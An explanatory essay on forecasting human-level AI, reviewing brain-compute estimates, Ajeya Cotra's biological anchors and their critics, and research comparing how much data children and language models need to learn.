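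In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), Aaronson recalls a dinner the evening before he heard that AI had apparently proved the hypothesis. Someone asked whether an AI proof was still several years away. He told them not to be sure, because AI had already proved that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function were at most 3/8 from the critical line.

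## Estimates built on the brain's computing power

Some forecasters have tried to calculate when machines will match people. They estimate how much computing a brain does, or how much it took to produce one, and work out when engineers will be able to afford the same amount.

### Counting the brain's operations

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early estimate of this kind in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He began with the retina because existing programs could already detect edges and motion, which is roughly what the retina does. He thought a computer would need about a billion calculations per second to replace a retina, and that the whole brain did about ten thousand times as much computing, or 10^13 calculations per second. If computers kept improving at the same rate, he wrote, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would reach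 it by 2030.

Both milestones came early. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a supercomputer of about that speed from 1,100 Apple desktop computers for roughly $5 million. By 2017 a $700 graphics card was fast enough, but neither it nor the supercomputer could think like a person.

People still disagree about when Moravec expected human-level AI. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, he first predicted AGI for 2010, then changed the date to 2040 in 1999. But readers discussing his 1988 book in the comments on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) found a passage that promises "human equivalence in 40 years", which would mean 2028. One of them, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, took Moravec to mean some time between 2010 and 2030, with a wide margin of error. If Moravec meant 2028 rather than 2010, his prediction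 could still come true.

In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith published a much more careful estimate, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know when to expect advanced AI. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of making the estimate.

Like Byrnes's estimate, the method Carlsmith trusted most starts with the 10^13 to 10^15 signals that cross the brain's synapses each second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 arithmetic operations to reproduce each signal's effect, the total is between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second. Carlsmith's second method was Moravec's, which scales up from the retina, a part of the brain that programs can imitate. He gave it less weight because nobody knows how typical the retina is of the rest of the brain.

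A third method uses physics to set an upper limit on the brain's computing power. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain cannot perform more operations per second than that. He mostly left to others the fourth method, which is based on how much information travels around the brain.

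Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 operations per second would more likely than not be enough to do what a brain does, and gave less than a 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10^21. A Japanese supercomputer could already perform 4 × 10^17. He warned that having powerful enough hardware did not mean human-level AI was close, because somebody would still have to create the software. In machine learning, training creates the software, and it takes vastly more computation than running the finished model.

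### Cotra's anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate how much computing it would take to train a "transformative" model with the methods of 2020. She meant a model that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, for example by raising economic growth from about 3% a year to 30%. She considered six possible answers, each with its own biological anchor.

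The lifetime anchor treats growing up as the training run. A brain that does 10^15 operations per second for 32 years, or about 10^9 seconds, does 10^24 in total. Cotra thought engineers would need about a thousand times more, because models already used far more data than people and babies may start with useful knowledge from evolution. She also noted that manufactured things tend to take much more energy to make than their natural counterparts. She still doubted this anchor. In 2019 DeepMind had trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, with about 10^23 operations for around $1 million. She reasoned that if a few thousand times as much computation were enough to transform the economy, some company would probably have paid for it.

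The evolution anchor counts the computing done by every nervous system since the first animals with neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that a typical one was like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does about 10^4 operations per second. Over 10^16 seconds of evolution, this comes to 10^41 operations. She thought engineers could probably do better, since evolution wasn't aimed at using computing efficiently. By her figures, AlphaStar's whole training run used less computing than one second of evolution, yet it learned far more than a jellyfish.

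The three neural-network anchors take the brain's speed as a guide to the size of the model. Cotra assumed a model that does 10^16 operations per subjective second, ten times her figure for the brain. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process what a person processes in one second. Such a model would have about 3 × 10^14 weights if it resembled the networks of 2020, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. She then used this formula:

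training operations = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α

*F* is the number of operations per subjective second, *P* is the number of weights, and *K* and α come from measurements of how much data it takes to train networks of different sizes. *H*, the effective horizon, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has improved the model. The horizon is one word for a model that predicts words, but it may be years for the founder of a company.

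Cotra worked through a smaller example, a model that can learn a new video game as quickly as a person. She assumed that the model would use 10^11 operations per subjective second and have 3 × 10^9 weights, with a horizon of one hour, or 3,600 seconds. With *K* at 1,700 and α at 0.8, it would have to practise on about 6.5 × 10^10 hour-long examples. Training would then take about 2 × 10^25 operations, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020. She thought this could explain why nobody had trained such a model.

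She was least sure about the horizon. She thought a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills quickly, as people do and networks at the time did not. Evolution may have produced this ability by selecting among animals over whole generations, so a model might need feedback over months or years to acquire it. But she also listed ways to avoid such a long horizon. Human teachers can reward a good step before its results are known, and a model can build a long argument out of short steps. OpenAI's program for the game Dota learned to beat people in 20-minute matches with a horizon of about two minutes.

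The genome anchor keeps the brain's speed and a horizon of years, but replaces the number of weights with the 7.5 × 10^8 bytes of information in human DNA. The idea is that engineers might, like evolution, search for short sets of instructions that grow into brains. Cotra was sceptical, partly because a mouse's genome is about as long as ours. If genome length determined the cost of training, a model that learns video games as people do would have cost only a few million dollars, and someone should already have built one.

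| Anchor | Source of the estimate | Median number of operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain's speed, feedback after about 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain's speed, as many weights as bytes of DNA | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain's speed, feedback after about 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
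| Neural network, long horizon | Brain's speed, feedback after about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's judgements of how likely each anchor is to be about right. The lifetime figure in the table is higher than a thousand times 10^24 because she ruled out amounts of computing that companies had already tried.

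### From a requirement to a date

To get a date, Cotra estimated when somebody could afford this much computing. She projected three trends, according to a summary by the research group Epoch AI. Better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years. The price of computing would halve every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output.

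Forecasters combine the first of these trends with the other two by using effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If effective compute grows by the same factor each year, the wait is

years = log(gap) ÷ log(yearly growth)

where the gap is the requirement divided by what the largest training run provides now. Cotra expected $1 billion to be available for one run in 2025, which at her prices would buy about 4 × 10^26 operations. The medium-horizon anchor needs 3 × 10^34, or 75 million times as much. Her three trends multiply to about 2.5-fold growth a year. The logarithm of 75 million is 7.9 and the logarithm of 2.5 is 0.4, so the wait is about 20 years, until 2045.

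Her actual forecast was somewhat later, because some anchors require much more computing power and because she expected spending and algorithmic progress to run into limits. It gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022).

Alexander was uneasy that four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050, even though they started from very different estimates. The formula explains most of this, because at 2.5-fold annual growth, a requirement a thousand times larger adds only about seven and a half years. When he quadrupled the weight on the lifetime anchor, doubled the weight on the evolution anchor, dropped the genome anchor and changed several of the trends, the median moved only to about 2065.

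The growth rates matter much more. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* kept requirements like Cotra's but used the slower growth rates that superforecasters had predicted in a tournament. This gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, whereas Cotra had estimated a 50% chance by 2052. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave only a 3.75% chance by 2070, so they evidently did not believe the rest of the model either.

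### Why 2052 now looks too late

By February 2026, when Alexander published *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, few people who expected current methods to succeed still thought AGI would take until the 2050s. He attributed most of the error to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She had expected algorithmic efficiency to grow about 1.3-fold a year, but it had grown about 3-fold. Computing power had grown 3.6-fold a year, a little faster than she expected. Combined, these gains increased effective compute 10.7-fold a year, compared with the roughly 3.6-fold her forecast implied for the same period.

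If the gap in 2020 was twelve orders of magnitude, from the roughly 10^23 operations that trained GPT-3 to 10^35, growth of 3.6-fold per year would close it in 12 ÷ 0.556, or about 22 years, which gives 2042. Growth of 10.7-fold per year would close it in 12 ÷ 1.029, or about 12 years, which gives 2032. Even the later date is earlier than Cotra's median, because she expected growth to slow after 2025. If the requirement is wrong by a factor of ten, either date moves by two years or less.

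Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not work on that goal directly. Alexander cites later research showing that progress is slow on easy tasks like matching AlexNet, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and much faster at the frontier.

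Cotra had warned readers that she spent the least time on this part. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* makes the same point about all three growth trends. Most of her work went into the biological estimates, whose combined range covers more than 20 orders of magnitude. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that she also gave the growth trends single values instead of ranges, which made the forecast overconfident.

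In 2023 Tom Davidson published a model that extended Cotra's to include the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. Its median forecast was 2043. In 2025 John Crox replaced Davidson's growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements, and the model gave 2030.

### Whether the biology was tested

Alexander thinks Cotra's forecast was a considerable achievement, since correcting one or two numbers makes it about right. Cotra was right that more computing power would keep producing better models, when many people doubted it. But someone could have made that claim about scaling without knowing anything about brains.

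The anchors themselves have hardly been tested. Epoch AI once projected that the largest training run of 2025 would use about 8 × 10^25 operations, and noted that this was below the median of all six anchors. If effective compute, which also accounts for better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year from 10^23 in 2020, it would have reached about 10^29 by 2026. That is above the median of the lifetime anchor but only a hundredth of the next one. AI has not sped up economic growth tenfold, so there is some evidence against the lifetime anchor, which Cotra already thought unlikely.

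We could learn more in the next few years. If the same growth continued, transformative AI in 2027 would correspond to about 10^30 operations, less than the median of any anchor except the lifetime one. Arrival in 2030 would correspond to about 2 × 10^33, close to the genome anchor, and arrival in 2035 to 10^38. Alexander notes that the most plausible anchor, a network like the brain with a horizon of hours to days, is near the middle of Cotra's range, so removing the others barely changes her forecast. He can't tell whether averaging many anchors worked as intended or she was lucky.

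The size of current models gives another reason to doubt these estimates. Cotra's framework implied that the AI of 2020 should be somewhat more capable than a bee and much less capable than a mouse. Some leading open models now have around a trillion weights, about as many as a mouse has synapses by her figures. They can write working software and pass law exams, but they can't find their way around a kitchen as a mouse can. Since the number of connections is a poor guide to how models compare with mice, it is hard to see why it would predict when a model will match a person.

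It is also unclear what it means to express a requirement in the operations of 2020. The conversion works if a new algorithm does the same job with less computing, but some algorithms do things their predecessors could not do with any amount. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy asked whether ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot with a few dozen scripted replies, could compete with GPT-3 however much computing it had. Christiano's figures for chess show that the saving from better algorithms depends on the level of play being matched. With modern algorithms, a program could have won the 1995 computer championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing, but no practical amount of computing would have let the 1995 algorithms match the programs of 2015.

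### Yudkowsky and Karnofsky

Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expected AGI much sooner than Cotra did, thought the whole method was a mistake. His main objection was that brains, evolution and computers use resources in different ways, so the amount one uses is a poor guide to the amount another will need. A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody should have expected AGI as soon as engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought Moravec had made this mistake in 1988 and that Cotra was repeating it with more elaborate numbers. He also noted that forecasters joke that strong AI is always thirty years away, and that Cotra's 2020 report fit this pattern by putting it at about 2050.

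Holden Karnofsky, who was then helping to run Open Philanthropy, thought the estimates could still set a rough limit. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the criticisms he had heard of the method but argued that if brute force would work and somebody could afford it by a certain year, AI should arrive by about that year, because anyone who found a cheaper way would only get there sooner. He replied to the example of the 20 watts that he would take electricity seriously too if AI kept improving as it used more of it, and if machines had reached the abilities of insects at about the power that insects use. He thought something like this was true of computing.

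Karnofsky reads the forecast as an upper limit, so an early arrival would do little to refute it. On that reading, it also deserves little credit for being close. Cotra herself treated her result as a rough central estimate, and by that standard it looks about twenty years too late.

The limit holds only if brute force works, which Yudkowsky doubted. He expected the design behind GPT-3 to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level, and he expected AGI to come from an undiscovered method. Current models have gone far past GPT-3 with much the same design, although developers have added reinforcement learning and long reasoning. As of early 2026, Alexander saw no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind. But Yudkowsky had also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first, so 2050 was too late either way. He seems to have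 been right that 2050 was too late, for a reason that had little to do with biology.

Even Cotra's estimate of the total computation done by evolution is not a safe upper limit on what training an AI could require. It counts only the computation done by animals' nervous systems. Repeating evolution would also require simulating the animals' environment, including food, weather and predators, in enough detail for intelligence to be useful.

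The brain shows that something with its abilities can exist and run on 20 watts. If Carlsmith is right, it also suggests that 10^15 operations per second are enough for a machine with the right software. It doesn't show how much effort people will need to find that software, or whether a different kind of software would need a thousand times less computing power. Alexander illustrates the problem with a Victorian scientist trying to predict when people will build spaceships. The scientist notices that the moon travels through space and concludes that ships will too once they are as big as the moon.

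Computing power is a better basis for forecasts than size was for the Victorian, because models improve as they get more of it. But Bartha's test also requires a reason to think that the same amount of computing power produces the same abilities in brains and models. Nobody has found one, and the comparison with mice is evidence against that claim.

### What forecasters use now

Forecasters still follow Cotra in estimating spending, prices and algorithmic progress separately, but many have replaced her brain-based estimates of the computing required with estimates based on measurements of AI. An Epoch AI model, for example, uses the same kinds of growth trends but takes its computing requirement from scaling laws, the measured relationships between an AI model's computing, data and errors. These laws set a limit on how much computing a transformative model should need.

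The AI Futures Project's 2025 model relies heavily on time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI systems can complete by how long those tasks would take a skilled person. It extends the trend in time horizons to the point where AI can do the programming at an AI company, then estimates how much faster research would go. Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE had already included this feedback, in which AI helps build better AI, but they still took their training requirements from Cotra's method. All these models depend on how much AI speeds up research, which could be as uncertain as Cotra's figure for algorithms. But the speedup is easier to check than the figure of 10^41 for evolution, because a company can time its own projects but can't rerun evolution.

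## How much data people and models need

Forecasters also compare people and machines by how much language they learn from, and words are easier to count than the operations in a brain. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to 200 million words over the roughly 100,000 waking hours before adulthood. He estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the human total, and 200 trillion is a million times.

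The human figure is rough. Recordings of children under four suggest that they hear a few million adult words a year, so a 12-year-old may have heard only tens of millions. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* collects the training totals that some developers of open models publish: 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Even the smallest of these is 74,000 times Patel's figure for a person, so more accurate counts will not close the gap in words.

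### Counting what children see

LeCun thinks that counting words leaves out most of what a child learns from. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, he counted bytes instead. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimated that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, so the child has received roughly 10^15 bytes of visual data. The text used to train a language model was then about 10^13 tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. By this count, the child has received about 50 times as much data as the model.

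*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* recalculates LeCun's estimate of how much visual data a child receives. LeCun assumes that each of two million nerve fibres carries 10 bytes a second, but measurements on guinea pigs suggest about 10 bits a second, and a person's two eyes see mostly the same things. These corrections reduce the flow to about 1.5 megabytes a second, or 300 terabytes by the age of 12. Training sets have meanwhile grown to about 80 terabytes of text. The child now has only about 4 times as much data as the model, or about 15 times as much if both are measured by information content instead of storage.

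Patel gets a very different answer because he converts everything a person senses into the tokens that a model with image and sound input would use. He estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. If the total is 100 billion, a model trained on 40 trillion tokens has had 400 times as much data as the person. Most of what reaches the eye in one second repeats the second before, and the two estimates differ mainly in how much of that repetition they count. Researchers can't say whether a child or a model gets more data overall until they agree on a unit.

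Blind people provide a better test of LeCun's explanation than further estimates of data volume. If people learned quickly because of the amount of sensory data they receive, those who lack nearly all of it should learn much more slowly. Byrnes believes that more than 99% of the data reaching the brain from the senses is visual, yet people born blind are as intelligent as anyone else, and so are deafblind people. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words.

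This means that LeCun's 10^15 bytes can't be the amount a learner needs. It doesn't show that a mind could manage with no senses, because a deafblind child can still learn the shape and weight of a chair by touch, and those facts may take few bytes to convey.

### How much data a larger model would save

People may also need less data because their brains are bigger than models. Patel puts the brain at 100 trillion synapses and leading models at roughly 5 trillion weights, and larger models need less data to reach the same loss. A scaling law gives an upper limit on how much data the extra size could save.

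In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models and fitted a formula to the results. Researchers call it the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model that the team built with it:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the loss, *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain for a perfect model, because text cannot be predicted completely. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

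1. Start with a compute-optimal model, which has the lowest loss possible for its training budget. The computing needed for training is proportional to *N* × *D*, so a 1% larger model has to make do with about 1% less data. At the optimum, this trade neither raises nor lowers the loss, which means that α × *A*/*N*^α = β × *B*/*D*^β.

2. The size term is therefore β/α = 0.28/0.34 = 0.82 times the data term. If the data term is *x*, the two add up to 1.82*x*.

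3. Now make the model infinitely large. The size term disappears, and only *x* is left.

4. Remove data until the data term has grown from *x* to 1.82*x*, which brings the loss back to where it started. The data term is proportional to 1/*D*^0.28, so *D* can shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5.

The result doesn't depend on *A*, *B* or *E*, so it is the same for small and huge training runs. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the original fit in 2024, and their exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37 give a factor of 7. Patel rounds the saving to about 10. A model the size of the brain, with 20 times as many weights as his leading model, would reduce the data needed by a factor of only about 4.5. Even an infinitely large model would need nearly 6,000 times as much data as a person, at the low end of Patel's range.

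The calculation applies the formula far beyond the models Hoffmann's team fitted it to, which had between 70 million and 16 billion weights and were trained on up to 500 billion tokens. Extending it to infinite size assumes that the two terms stay separate, so that a huge model gets no more out of each token than a small one. It also assumes that the basic design and the kind of text stay the same. Comparing the model with the brain further assumes that a synapse does about as much as a weight.

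Equal loss may not mean equal ability, either. Language models were already better than people at predicting the next word in 2022, so a person who has heard 200 million words isn't on the Chinchilla curve. Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. The calculation gives good support to the narrower claim that making current models bigger will not by itself reduce their need for data to a human level.

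Developers have also had little reason to use less data while text was easy to get. Training on the same text four times works almost as well as training once on four times as much text. In 2025 Zitong Yang and colleagues had a model write new documents related to those already in its training set. Training on the original and new documents together produced up to 60% of the improvement that 20 times more real text would have brought. Part of the gap between people and models therefore comes from developers' choices, although nobody has shown that methods like these could reduce the data needed by a factor of thousands.

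### Evolution as pretraining

Amodei places pretraining somewhere between evolution and learning, which implies that a model needs trillions of tokens partly to make up for what evolution gave people. Patel objects that the genome is too small to store a trained network, because human DNA holds about 750 megabytes and a leading model's weights take up terabytes. Patel thinks evolution more likely supplied good settings and goals for the brain's learning, and that people acquire the equivalent of weights during their lives.

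He is right about the weights, but a short instruction can save a lot of data. A few lines of code can make a network detect the same features in every part of an image, so it doesn't have to learn what a cat looks like in each corner separately. A drive to explore may be just as compact. Agent57, a DeepMind program that rewarded itself for finding anything new, was the first to beat a standard human score on all 57 games in a set of Atari games. The limit on genome size rules out inherited knowledge on the scale of a language model, but evolution could still explain much of the difference in speed.

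The forum essay *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* rejects the comparison between evolution and training for a different reason. Nearly everything a brain learns is lost when its owner dies, whereas developers keep the weights that training produces. A brain that changes its connections twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, after which evolution makes one small change to the genome. The essay uses this difference to criticize forecasts that AI will make a sudden leap like the one humans made over other animals. It attributes the human leap to culture, which allowed each generation to pass on some of what it had learned.

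The 200 million words a child hears come from people who inherited the discoveries of earlier generations, and Patel's total doesn't include the experience it took to make those discoveries. But language models learn from the writings of the same culture, so this omission can't explain why they need more words than a child does.

Patel's stronger objection is that if trillions of tokens make up for evolution, a pretrained model should learn its next skill about as easily as an educated adult does. Instead, he says, developers hire hundreds of experts or more for each skill to write examples and scoring rules. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt one task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student does a textbook problem once or twice.

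Amodei had already replied to this in his interview with Patel. He said developers train models on many tasks in the hope that they will generalize to others, not to teach them each skill separately. He compared this to the step from GPT-1, which OpenAI trained on a narrow range of fiction, to GPT-2, which learned from a broad sample of the web and began to do things nobody had trained it for. If he is right, models should need fewer examples to learn each new skill as the range of training tasks grows. Developers could measure whether this happens, which would be more informative than further argument about genomes.

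### Experience and algorithms

People also use what they learned earlier in life. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested how much this helps in a simple video game of platforms and ladders by making versions that hid different clues. One version replaced recognizable objects with plain blocks. Others added decoy blocks, used textures to disguise which surfaces a player could stand on, made things that worked alike look different, or turned the whole game on its side.

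People normally finished the game in under 2 minutes, but they took over 20 when the researchers hid the main clues about objects all at once. They explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorizing moves. A learning program that played a smaller, related game was hardly affected when objects lost their familiar appearance, because it had started with no information about what ladders are for. But it took longer to learn when similar things no longer looked alike.

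Knowledge that players already had therefore made them at least ten times faster at learning this game. The true factor is probably larger, since even in the hardest version they still knew that objects persist and that pressing keys moves a character. In 2021, Pedro Tsividis and colleagues built knowledge of objects, physics and goals into a program, and it learned simple Atari-style games almost as quickly as people do. This shows how valuable such knowledge is, but not that a neural network could acquire it with little training, because their program was not a neural network trained in the usual way.

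Pretraining helps a language model learn from a prompt, just as knowing about horses helps a child learn "zebra" from one picture. But a model needs a great deal of training text before it can do this in-context learning. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that in-context learning was not reliable in models trained on a human-sized amount of text. It cites earlier work that found that the circuits needed for in-context learning form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, more than ten times the number of words in a human upbringing.

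Byrnes, like Sutskever, thinks the brain also has a better learning algorithm. He points to differences in how brains work: they keep learning throughout life, and they plan by predicting what their actions will lead to.

Some existing programs learn quickly in this second way. EfficientZero V2 starts from random weights and builds an internal model of each Atari game, which it uses to plan and to learn more from its past moves. After about two hours of play per game, it beat the human score on 15 of 26 games. It did terribly at some others, such as Private Eye, a detective game that rarely awards points, where it scored 100 and people scored about 70,000. So a known algorithm can learn from as little play as a person gets, at least where rewards come often, but it needs more computing for each move it learns from.

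Byrnes doubts that such results close the gap, because he thinks imagined practice should count. The game-playing program AlphaZero played 40 million games against itself. If someone showed that it needed only 100 real games and could have imagined the rest, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how it learns. A company short of real data can ignore imagined games if it has enough computing power, but anyone who wants to know whether the brain has a better algorithm has to count them.

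### Training models on a child's share of words

Researchers can also give a model about as much language as a child gets and see what it learns. BabyLM, an annual contest that began in 2023, limits each model's training text to 10 million or 100 million words. Its standard collection includes conversations with children, film subtitles, children's stories and articles from Simple English Wikipedia. Since 2025 the organizers have limited models to the equivalent of ten passes through the text, because children don't hear the same sentences dozens or hundreds of times.

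The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviewed the results of BabyLM and similar studies. The best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual adults score about 90%, and children have nearly adult grammar by age five, after hearing about 50 million words.

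Models did much worse on constructions that children rarely hear but still get right. To turn "the boy who is smiling can run" into a question, a speaker has to move "can" to the front, although "is" comes earlier. Models trained on 10 million words were barely better than chance at questions like this, and training on 50 million words didn't help. On a broader set of such constructions, a model trained on 10 million words scored 65%.

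Bazin and colleagues also found that the type of text made little difference. Models trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children did no better on BLiMP than models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. Entrants have often presented easy text before hard text, without consistent gains. If children learn quickly because adults choose their words well, current models don't benefit from the same help.

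Pictures haven't helped much so far either. No entrant in the track for text and images beat the organizers' own models in 2024 or in 2025, when there was only one entrant. Charpentier and colleagues suspect that the image data they supplied was partly to blame. In the 100-million-word text track, the winning design from 2024 still outperformed the new entries in 2025.

BabyLM's 2026 round added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. An autonomous AI research system called Qiushi Engine developed the model that led the 10-million-word leaderboard on September 8 (Yang, Zhu et al., *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, 2026). The ten entries compared in the paper scored between 67% and 73% on the BLiMP grammar test. The earlier 81% isn't directly comparable because it predates the limit on repetition. On a test of everyday physical common sense, where guessing would give 37.5%, the same entries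 scored between 36% and 41%. Models can evidently learn a good deal of grammar from ten million words, but these entries showed almost no physical common sense.

*Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026) tested whether a built-in prior would help models learn from less data. Seven-month-old infants can learn a pattern such as ABA from a few made-up syllables and recognize it in new ones, so the researchers gave their models a separate mechanism for handling relations between words. Trained on 10 million words, these models did better on BLiMP than matching standard ones, especially on sentence structure. Their best model ranked sixth of 55 in the 100-million-word track, so this prior helps but doesn't come close to closing the gap with people.

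### Learning words through a child's eyes

BabyLM's text tracks leave out what a child sees while people are talking. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1% of his waking life in that period and included 37,500 transcribed utterances. The model learned to represent a video frame and the words spoken at that moment with similar lists of numbers, and to represent mismatched frames and words with dissimilar ones.

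The researchers tested the model by giving it a word such as "crib" and four frames from the child's video. It chose the right frame 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 66.7%. When the researchers shuffled the training utterances so that they no longer matched the video, the score fell to 26.7%, which shows that the model had learned from words paired with images. For many words, it needed only 10 to 100 examples.

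The model did much worse with unfamiliar pictures. Shown photographs of single objects on a white background, it chose correctly 34.7% of the time, compared with 99.4% for CLIP. Brenden Lake, the study's senior author, told Scientific American that today's models can generalize meaningfully from less input than they get. His results support this for some common nouns in familiar surroundings, but the extra data made a large difference on the unfamiliar pictures.

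In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning through a child's egocentric input* (2025), Vong and Lake repeated the study with three children and seven times as much data. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. Its best model chose the right photograph for 81.6% of common nouns, but the part of the model that processes images had already trained on about 1.7 billion pictures from the internet. When the researchers trained that part on the children's videos alone, the scores were far lower.

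This suggests that learning to see is harder than learning to name things, at least for a system that already sees well. Frank and colleagues leave open whether infants get this ability from evolution or from visual experience in their first months. Only about 10% of the utterances in their recordings referred to something visible in the frame. A model trained on just those utterances scored 88.8%, higher than one trained on all of them, so even for a child's data, the number of words is a poor measure of how much there is to learn from.

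These models also go through the recordings repeatedly and in random order, which no child can do. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) describes a model that trains on a child's video once, in chronological order, but stores and replays some earlier moments. It learned many words but was still well behind a model trained in the usual way.

### The order in which children and models learn

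If models learned language in the same order as children, a forecaster could use a child's progress to guess what a model would learn next. Since 2025, BabyLM has tested whether models and children learn words in the same order. The organizers estimate when a model learns each word by checking how well it predicts that word at different stages of training, then compare these estimates with parents' reports of when children learn the same words.

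The results have mostly been poor. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, one score averages how well a model matches the order in which children learn words and how well it matches adults' reading times. The highest score among the ten models was 4.1, where 100 would be perfect agreement. The reading part can't be negative, so no model's correlation with the children's order can have been above about 0.08. One model scored −3.7, so its order ran slightly opposite to the children's. However, a 2025 entry called MoEP did particularly well on this measure, so the mismatch may not be inevitable.

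In 2022, Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen, who devised the method, found a likely reason. How common a word is affects when language models learn it much more than when children do. Children often learn the names of things they can see and touch before words such as "the" that they hear far more often, but training on text alone gives a word like "ball" no special advantage.

The match is closer for grammar. In 2023, Linnea Evanson and colleagues trained 48 copies of GPT-2 and compared their progress with the speech of 54 children between 18 months and six years old. Like children, the models learned skills in a consistent order, and some but not all of the stages were the same. The models improved on even the hardest skills from the start of training, while they were still learning the easy ones.

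Children also learn at a different pace, improving extremely fast during their second year while the models improve more gradually. Frank and colleagues assumed that a child is awake for 4,000 hours a year, so their entire collection corresponds to about seven months of experience. One-year-olds have had more than that but recognize few of the nouns in the test. A comparison of learning efficiency would therefore have favoured the model with internet-trained vision at 12 months, but the child at 24 months.

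### What the gap predicts

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* contrasts two views of what the difference in data implies. Bouchard thinks AGI is not close, while Byrnes guesses that even training one might take only a single gaming graphics card. Byrnes replied that his guess rests mainly on how much computing he thinks the brain does, and that the data gap is only somewhat relevant to it. He also said the two views are compatible, because an algorithm could be very efficient and still take decades to discover.

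The essay argues against both forecasts. It claims that most ways to save data, such as planning with an internal model or generating practice material, require more computing per real example. On that view, training an AGI would take at least a thousand times more computing than the best consumer graphics card can provide, but it wouldn't require a completely new approach. Each of the three forecasts depends on how the gap is explained, and the size of the gap is consistent with all three.

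The gap is also a poor guide to whether AI will be commercially useful. A person who had to read every public computer program before becoming a competent programmer would never be worth training, as Patel says, because she could work on only one project at a time. But a company can copy a trained model as often as it likes. If training cost $5 billion and customers used the model for 50 billion sessions, training would add ten cents to the cost of each session. According to Amodei, Anthropic's revenue grew to about $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. Customers were willing to pay for models that had needed far more data than any employee, though these revenue figures don't show whether the models were profitable.

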